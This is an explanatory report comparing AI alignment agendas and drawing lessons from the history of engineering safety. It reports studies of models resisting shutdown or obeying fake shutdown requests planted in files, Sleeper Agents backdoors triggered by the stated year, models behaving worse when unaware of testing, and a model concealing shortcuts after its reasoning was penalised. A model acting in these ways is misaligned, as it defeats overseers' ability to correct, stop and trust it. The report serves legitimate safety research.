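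Without the signature check, most models complied less often. On one collection, the failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read. The right response to these was to keep working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. A test that included only genuine requests would therefore have rewarded models that obey any shutdown request.

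The wording of a test also made a large difference in an earlier experiment. Thorstad describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models that asking for the next mathematics problem would shut them down. Three of the models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained exactly how to comply, so some of the apparent resistance may have been confusion about which instruction took priority.

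A perfect score would not prove that a model always complies. Each model faced 3,000 tests per collection. If these were independent samples of real use, a model that failed one time in a thousand would still pass them all about 5% of the time. The tests share only 50 tasks and six requests, so they are weaker evidence than independent samples would be. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, although outside judges found the tests based on real conversations harder to recognise.

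### Systems built for study

Alignment researchers build "model organisms", AI systems with a known fault, to study how the fault arises and whether anyone can find or remove it, much as biologists study fruit flies partly to learn about other animals. The models with planted objectives that auditors examined are one example.

Another is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour often survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

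Building a model that inserts faulty code in 2024 is a small synthesis problem, but the purpose is analysis. Any model that does this meets the specification, but some may be less useful for the research. Researchers want to learn about faults that arise by accident, and a fault they plant may be easier or harder to remove. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

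Wentworth proposed the selection theorems programme in 2021. Researchers assume that training, evolution or a market selects systems for success in many environments, and try to prove what all the successful systems must have in common. This is an analysis problem, even though the systems may not exist yet, because the result is knowledge about every system that meets a specification.

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned a model of its environment, and that observers can recover this model from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent has to choose between making a lever work at most k times in 100 pulls and making it work more than k times. If its choice changes when k is about 70, it has in effect estimated that the lever works about 70% of the time. The theorem implies that such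 an agent contains a model for interpretability researchers to find, but it doesn't show where the model is in the network or what the agent wants.

### The agendas side by side

| Agenda | Class | Specification | Who or what builds the system | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Synthesis | Formal limits on harm in a world model | People or AI, with a verifier | No proof, or harm that the model omitted |
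| Corrigibility | Synthesis | Five requirements about shutdown | People write the goal; training has to instil it | An impossibility proof, or resistance to shutdown |
| Assistance games | Synthesis | Help a person whose reward is unknown | A planning or training algorithm | The assistant acts against the person's wishes |
| Debate | Synthesis | Honesty wins | People write the rules; training finds the debaters | The judge accepts false answers |
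| Constitutions and model specifications | Synthesis | A prose document | Training, often with AI judges | Conduct that breaks the text, though readers may disagree |
| Patterning and intentional design | Synthesis | A desired behaviour or internal change | Training on chosen data or rewards | A missed target, or a measurement that no longer tracks behaviour |
| Sparse networks | Synthesis | Good predictions from few connections | Training | Poor predictions, or circuits nobody can read |
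| Reward inference | Analysis | None | The agent already exists | Wrong predictions, or several rewards that fit |
| Interpretability | Analysis | None | The network already exists | Interventions that contradict the explanation, or rival explanations |
| Evaluations | Analysis | Part of the intended behaviour | The model already exists | Faults in use that the tests missed |
| Model organisms | Analysis | A planted fault | Researchers, by training | Findings that do not apply to ordinary models |
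| Selection theorems | Analysis | Success in many environments | Any process that selects for success | A successful system without the predicted property |

For some agendas, the type of problem depends on how the agenda is used. Designing the rules of a debate is a synthesis problem, but using a debate to check whether a particular answer is true is a verification problem. Reward inference is analysis if the goal is to learn what a person values, but it is a step in synthesis if the goal is only to build a machine that drives as well as an expert.

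Evaluations are the agenda that shifts most easily from analysis to synthesis. When a developer retrains a model until it passes a test, the test becomes the score for a search, which makes it part of a synthesis problem. In an experiment by Anthropic, AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception, and used safety benchmarks to score each method. The best method still worked in a separate audit with longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large. The search was synthesis, but the audit was analysis, and it was informative because the agents had not been searching for high scores on it.

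### Whether the distinction collapses

A critic could say the classification means little because every synthesis method contains analysis, and verification often contains synthesis. Even Hudson's agent has to predict what each action would earn.

All of this is true of methods, but the four questions are about problems. Learning that x + y fails to return the larger of two numbers is enough for someone who only wanted to know whether it was correct, but a programmer who needs the larger number still has to find a program that works. The programmer can also choose any correct program, whereas an auditor cannot choose one explanation over another because it is more reassuring.

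The critic is right that the label does not show which kind of work takes the most effort. Trusting a network found by search may mostly require analysis. Calling constitutional training a synthesis problem does not mean that Anthropic needs fewer people to examine the result.

### Who finds the specification

Researchers usually divide the field in other ways. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, divides a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute into highly reliable agents, agents that tolerate errors, and value specification. Value specification is the work of finding a specification, whereas the four questions start from a given specification.

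adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, distinguishes research that clarifies problems and looks for approaches from research that tests ideas and adapts existing fields such as machine learning. Rob Bensinger of the institute suggested two scales instead, from today's kind of AI to new kinds and from whiteboards to code. Both divisions cut across synthesis and analysis. Corrigibility and selection theorems are both mostly whiteboard work, for example, while patterning and evaluations both rely on experiments.

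In *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, Holtman (2021) makes the division closest to this report's. Large computing projects often have a specification team, which works out with the people affected what a system should do, and an implementation team, which builds it. Holtman argues that machine-learning researchers treat the reward function as the whole specification and leave writing it to someone else. In his experience, most technical experts resist joining the specification team. He suspects that many like the idea of learning rewards from people because it might spare them from negotiating a specification.

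Holtman gives the example of a company whose AI system maximises profit after fines. The system learns to provide an expensive service only to customers who are likely to complain to the regulator. Programmers could multiply the fines by 100 in the reward function, or remove the regulator from the system's model of the world so that it cannot plan around fines. But first people have to decide whether treating customers this way is acceptable, which he considers a question for public debate.

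This supports the stronger objection that the main difficulty in alignment is finding the specification, which is neither synthesis nor analysis. Part of that search does count as synthesis, because Soares and colleagues looked for a formula that would meet five requirements. But they had no earlier specification from which to choose those requirements, and they could not have settled the choice by measuring an existing system. The objection is therefore right that the two classes do not cover all alignment research.

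Work on synthesis can still improve a specification by exposing its consequences. Bloem and colleagues found mistakes in the bus arbiter's requirements that way, and the coin and mechanical arm examples showed that indifference to shutdown was not quite what anyone wanted. Soares and colleagues also found a conflict between preserving the shutdown button and pursuing the normal goal. Their mathematics did not determine how much time and effort an agent should spend on keeping the button working, and an agent told to keep it working regardless of the effort required might spend all its resources checking it again and again.

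## Whether explanation came before design in engineering

People who worry about advanced AI often argue that engineers must understand a technology before they can build it reliably. Flint starts from a version of this claim, that people need to know how a complex artefact works before they can trust it. Quanta Magazine (2021) credits the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the opposite view, that practice can come first and lead to theory. Its main example is thermodynamics, which emerged only after long experimentation with steam engines.

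The same history shows that engineers may know how a machine works without knowing how it fails, or the reverse.

### Steam engines and their boilers

Thomas Newcomen's first successful steam engine pumped water from a mine in 1712. Engineers built and improved steam engines for more than a century before the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how they work in 1824.

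Early steam engine builders did have some science to draw on. In the 1760s James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, found that a Newcomen engine wasted much of its steam on reheating the cylinder, which cooled at every stroke. He added a separate vessel for condensing the steam so the cylinder could stay hot. According to the University of Houston, Watt experimented on heat and discussed the subject with Joseph Black, one of its pioneers. Watt later credited Black with teaching him how to reason and experiment, but denied that Black's theory of heat had suggested the condenser.

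Carnot showed that there is a limit to how much work any engine can get from heat. In modern terms,

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tcold / Thot,

where both temperatures start from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, no engine can turn more than 19% of the heat into work. With steam at 180 °C, the limit rises to 33%. Engineers had already found that hotter, high-pressure steam saved fuel, and the theory explained why. It also showed where improvement had to stop. If a customer wants 40% from the second engine, the specification is unrealisable, and nobody has to examine a particular design to know this. Later inventors could start from the theory. Rudolf Diesel did so in the 1890s, and his 1897 engine reached about 26%, far above the steam engines of the time.

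Carnot's formula for engine efficiency does not cover boiler safety. Hotter steam made engines more efficient, but it usually meant higher pressure, which made explosions more dangerous. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) explains that engineers built high-pressure boilers before they had a good understanding of how boilers fail, and that for decades they learned largely from accidents.

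The historian Louis Hunter estimated that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. In 1824 Congress considered banning high-pressure engines on steamboats. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the proposal died because the session was nearly over and members had almost no information about boilers. The federal government later paid the Franklin Institute, a society of Philadelphia mechanics and inventors, to investigate the explosions. Its researchers ran experiments to test popular explanations, including the idea that red-hot iron split water into gases that exploded.

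Trial and error was already making steamboats safer. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* analyses records of explosions, deaths and traffic, and finds that boiler safety per passenger-mile had improved steadily from the beginning. An 1838 safety law made little difference, but an 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first. The study suggests that federal research on boilers may have mattered more than the regulations. Even so, an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people in 1865.

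LeCun's view is therefore right about building a useful steam engine. But making engines reliable took much longer, and much of the knowledge came from failures that killed people.

### Propellers without a complete theory

Aircraft designers in the 1910s had theories of how propellers work, but could not rely on them to predict the best shape. William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University set out to find it by measurement instead. Their work became a standard example in the history of technology after Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, wrote a case study of it in 1979.

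Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes tests on 48 model propellers, each about 3 feet across, in a wind tunnel built in the winter of 1916–17. The researchers spread the shapes fairly evenly over the range that designers might use, rather than looking for a single best one. In each run they held the wind speed roughly constant, usually at about 30 or 40 miles per hour, varied the propeller's rotation speed, and measured its thrust and the torque needed to drive it.

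A scaling rule let designers apply the results to full-size propellers:

thrust = C · ρ · n² · D⁴.

Here ρ is the density of the air, n is the number of turns per second and D is the diameter. The number C depends mainly on the propeller's shape and on V/(nD), where V is the speed of the air. A 9-foot propeller moving at 120 miles per hour has the same V/(nD) as a 3-foot model in a 40-mile-per-hour wind, if both turn at the same rate. The designer can take C from the model test and expect 3⁴, or 81, times the model's thrust, without knowing exactly how the air moves around the blades.

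The rule leaves out some effects, such as those that occur when the blade tips approach the speed of sound. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, therefore checked model results against five full-size propellers on an aircraft.

Other engineers put usable rules before complete explanations. Watts (1920) warned readers of a propeller textbook that it did not contain a strictly mathematical theory, but hoped to satisfy anyone who wanted to design a propeller for actual use. The data then helped theory when *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* used the measurements to examine whether the usual physical explanation of propellers was sound.

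Theory was still useful. Durand used an existing theory to shape the fan that drove air through the tunnel. Vincenti also compared the Wright brothers with their French rivals. The Wrights used calculations and wind-tunnel tests to reject poor designs before flight, while the French relied much more on trying out designs in the air. Vincenti's *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* distinguishes using a theory to understand the physical world from testing how well it serves designers.

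Forty-eight model propellers were enough to be useful because a few numbers describe a propeller's shape, and performance usually changes gradually with those numbers. A designer could therefore estimate the performance of a shape between two tested ones. No comparably short list of numbers describes every prompt to a language model, and a small change in wording can produce a very different answer.

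### The Comet

De Havilland, the British company that built the first jet airliner, the Comet, had far more theory than Newcomen and did more testing than the rules required. The Comet entered passenger service in May 1952. At cruising height, its cabin pressure exceeded the outside pressure by up to 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than in most other airliners.

The rules required a cabin designed to withstand twice the difference between the air pressure inside and outside it in flight. De Havilland designed its cabin for two and a half times this difference and tested sections of it at twice. The company and the regulator believed that a cabin that passed such a test would not fail through fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads.

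By 1953 engineers were less sure, so de Havilland repeatedly pressurised the front section of a cabin. It lasted 18,000 cycles before a crack at the corner of a window ended the test. The company expected an aircraft to make about 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample.

In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet services while a committee looked for possible causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely, and engineers modified the aircraft to deal with every cause they could imagine. Flights resumed on 23 March, although nobody knew why the aircraft had broken up. Sixteen days later another Comet, with 900 pressurised flights, crashed near Naples.

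Government researchers then put a complete Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of its cabin to imitate flights. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The cabin failed at a window corner after 3,060 flights, 1,230 of them real. The stress at the edge of the corner was probably over 40,000 pounds per square inch. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over a few inches of metal. Wreckage from the sea off Elba also showed fatigue at the corner of a window.

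The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) concluded that fatigue had caused the Elba accident and gave a likely reason why the 1953 test had been so misleading. De Havilland had earlier pressurised the same section to twice the normal level to show that the cabin was strong, which permanently stretched the metal at the most heavily stressed points. This would have lowered the stress there in later cycles, so the section probably lasted longer than a real cabin would.

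Even without this effect, testing one specimen would have been weak evidence. At such high stresses, the lives of nominally identical structures can differ by a factor of nine or more, and a single test cannot show whether the specimen is one of the strong ones.

The inquiry advised designers to calculate the stresses throughout a cabin in more detail, check them with gauges, and test complete cabins under both steady and repeated loads. Hansard (1955) records the minister telling Parliament that the government accepted all of the recommendations and that pressurised aircraft would generally need a tank test. The redesigned Comet came too late to keep its lead. The Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* says that finding and fixing the fault took four years, by which time the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 dominated the market.

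The Comet airliner is evidence against the idea that understanding a machine makes it safe. The inquiry found that de Havilland had followed good engineering practice for the time and that nobody had wilfully taken unnecessary risks. The company's engineers understood pressure cabins well enough to build one and convince the regulator, but they underestimated the stress at the corners of the windows.

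Such surprises continued even as engineers learned more. In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its upper fuselage in flight. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses this accident to challenge the assumption that every failure results from an error that someone could have foreseen.

### Counting how people found new drugs

Drug discovery offers the closest thing to a numerical comparison. In phenotypic screening, researchers test compounds on cells or animals and look for a useful effect, without needing to know its cause. In target-based discovery, they first choose a molecule, usually a protein, that seems to be involved in a disease, then look for a compound that acts on it.

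Researchers found many antibiotics simply by recording whether bacteria grew. According to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*, they usually worked out later how a successful antibiotic killed bacteria, often many years after its approval.

In 2011, David Swinney and Jason Anthony compared the two methods by counting the first-in-class drugs approved in the United States. A first-in-class drug works in a way that no earlier approved drug does. Jörg Eder and colleagues made another count in 2014. *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery* gives both sets of results.

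| | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Found without a target | 28 (37%) | 33 (30%) |
| Found from a target | 17 (23%) | 78 (70%) |

Much of the disagreement concerns biologics, drugs such as antibodies that are made in living cells. Swinney and Anthony put 25 biologics in a separate group, while Eder and colleagues counted 33 as target-based. If Swinney and Anthony had also counted their 25 as target-based, the target-based total would have been 42 against 28, instead of 17 against 28.

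The two teams also defined screening differently. Eder and colleagues traced 33 drugs to work without a target, but attributed only eight of them to phenotypic screening. The other 25 came from research that started with compounds whose effects were already known.

Even without biologics, the target-based method leads in the later count by 45 to 33, so these definitions do not explain the whole difference. The five extra years probably explain some of the rest, since target-based projects from the 1990s had more time to reach the market. The teams may also have classified some drugs differently.

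*Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022* (Okuyama, 2023) is a newer count, but it groups drugs differently, by what they act on and their type, so it does not settle the question. The share of antibody drugs rose sharply in 2015–2018, and drugs made from nucleic acids, such as RNA, have also become more common. Developers usually make both kinds to act on a molecule they have already identified, so the target-based share has probably grown.

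None of these counts includes the projects that failed. Suppose 1,000 screening projects produced the 28 drugs and 200 target-based projects produced the 17. The success rates would then be 2.8% and 8.5%, making target-based work about three times as productive. If the numbers of projects were reversed, screening would have a much higher success rate. *Zebrafish small molecule screens* argues that screening was in fact more productive, because target-based work received a disproportionate share of the money for two decades and still produced fewer first-in-class drugs. That argument depends on accepting a count similar to Swinney and Anthony's.

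The comparison is also limited evidence about the role of explanation, because target-based researchers may still test millions of compounds. They too find drugs by search, but with a theory about where to look. Regulators require trials in people before approving a drug, whichever method produced it. Because those trials measure the drug's effects, doctors can trust it even if nobody knows its mechanism, although rare or delayed harms may appear only later.

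### Making the comparison fair

Anyone comparing these records has to decide what counts as success. A synthesis project succeeds if it produces a system that meets its specification without too much expense or harm from failures along the way. An analysis project succeeds if it correctly predicts something that nobody has yet tested, or identifies a fault that engineers can then fix. Newcomen's engine succeeded in the first sense and Carnot's limit in the second. A fair assessment of building without theory has to count the boilers that exploded as well as the steam engines that worked.

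The successes that survive give a misleading picture of both design and explanation. Museums display engines that worked, and people remember the names of approved drugs, but most failed inventions and compounds are forgotten. Failed explanations are forgotten too. Even a successful theory may contain serious mistakes, as Carnot's did when he assumed that heat flowed through an engine without being used up, like water through a mill.

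The successes in other fields, such as CT scanners and the matching of doctors with hospitals, also come partly from people choosing problems they could solve. These successes do not show how well synthesis or analysis would work on a problem chosen for its importance.

Building first and explaining later is much more attractive when mistakes show up quickly and do little damage:

| Case | How soon a fault appeared | Cost of a failure |
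|---|---|---|
| Model propellers | During a run in the tunnel | At most a broken model |
| Steamboat boilers | Without warning, sometimes after years of use | More than 1,100 lives in the worst case |
| Comet cabins | After 900 to 1,290 flights | Everyone on board, and a grounded fleet |
| New drugs | During years of trials, or later | Money, and harm to volunteers or patients |

### Whether these conditions hold for advanced AI

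In some ways AI developers are better placed than any of these engineers. They can copy a model, run it on thousands of tests in a day and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. They can record every internal calculation, whereas the Comet's investigators had to trawl the Mediterranean for pieces of the cabin. Weaker models also make many visible, fairly harmless mistakes. If more capable models fail in similar ways, researchers can find and explain the faults before they become dangerous. AI systems can do much of this testing themselves. An optimist can reasonably expect AI development to resemble the propeller tests more than the steamboats, with understanding growing alongside ability.

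A pessimist can answer that AI tests may fail in a way that propeller tests cannot. A boiler behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved somewhat worse when researchers suppressed its suspicion that it was being tested. Training can also spoil a test, much as the extra pressure spoiled de Havilland's. When a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a Google model's written reasoning, the model left a larger share of its shortcuts unmentioned.

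Experience with weaker systems may also fail to reveal faults that matter only in stronger ones. Steam pumps stay in place, so their builders never needed brakes. Someone who had studied every pump accident could still have built a steam carriage with no way to stop it. Similarly, developers cannot learn what a stronger model would do with an opportunity to escape their control by studying a model too weak to escape.

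AI failures may be harder to contain as well. Comet cabins varied, so two burst while most of the fleet was intact, and the minister could ground the rest. Copies of an AI model are identical and may all fail under the same conditions. A developer can shut down the copies it runs, but not those that other people have downloaded or stolen. Even when people can stop, they may not wait for an explanation. Officials allowed the Comet to fly again while the cause was unknown.

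The optimistic case is strong for faults that are frequent, visible and reversible, such as false statements or bugs in code, but much weaker for a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious harm. The disagreement depends largely on whether less capable models will show clear signs of that problem first, and the history of boilers and aircraft cannot settle this.
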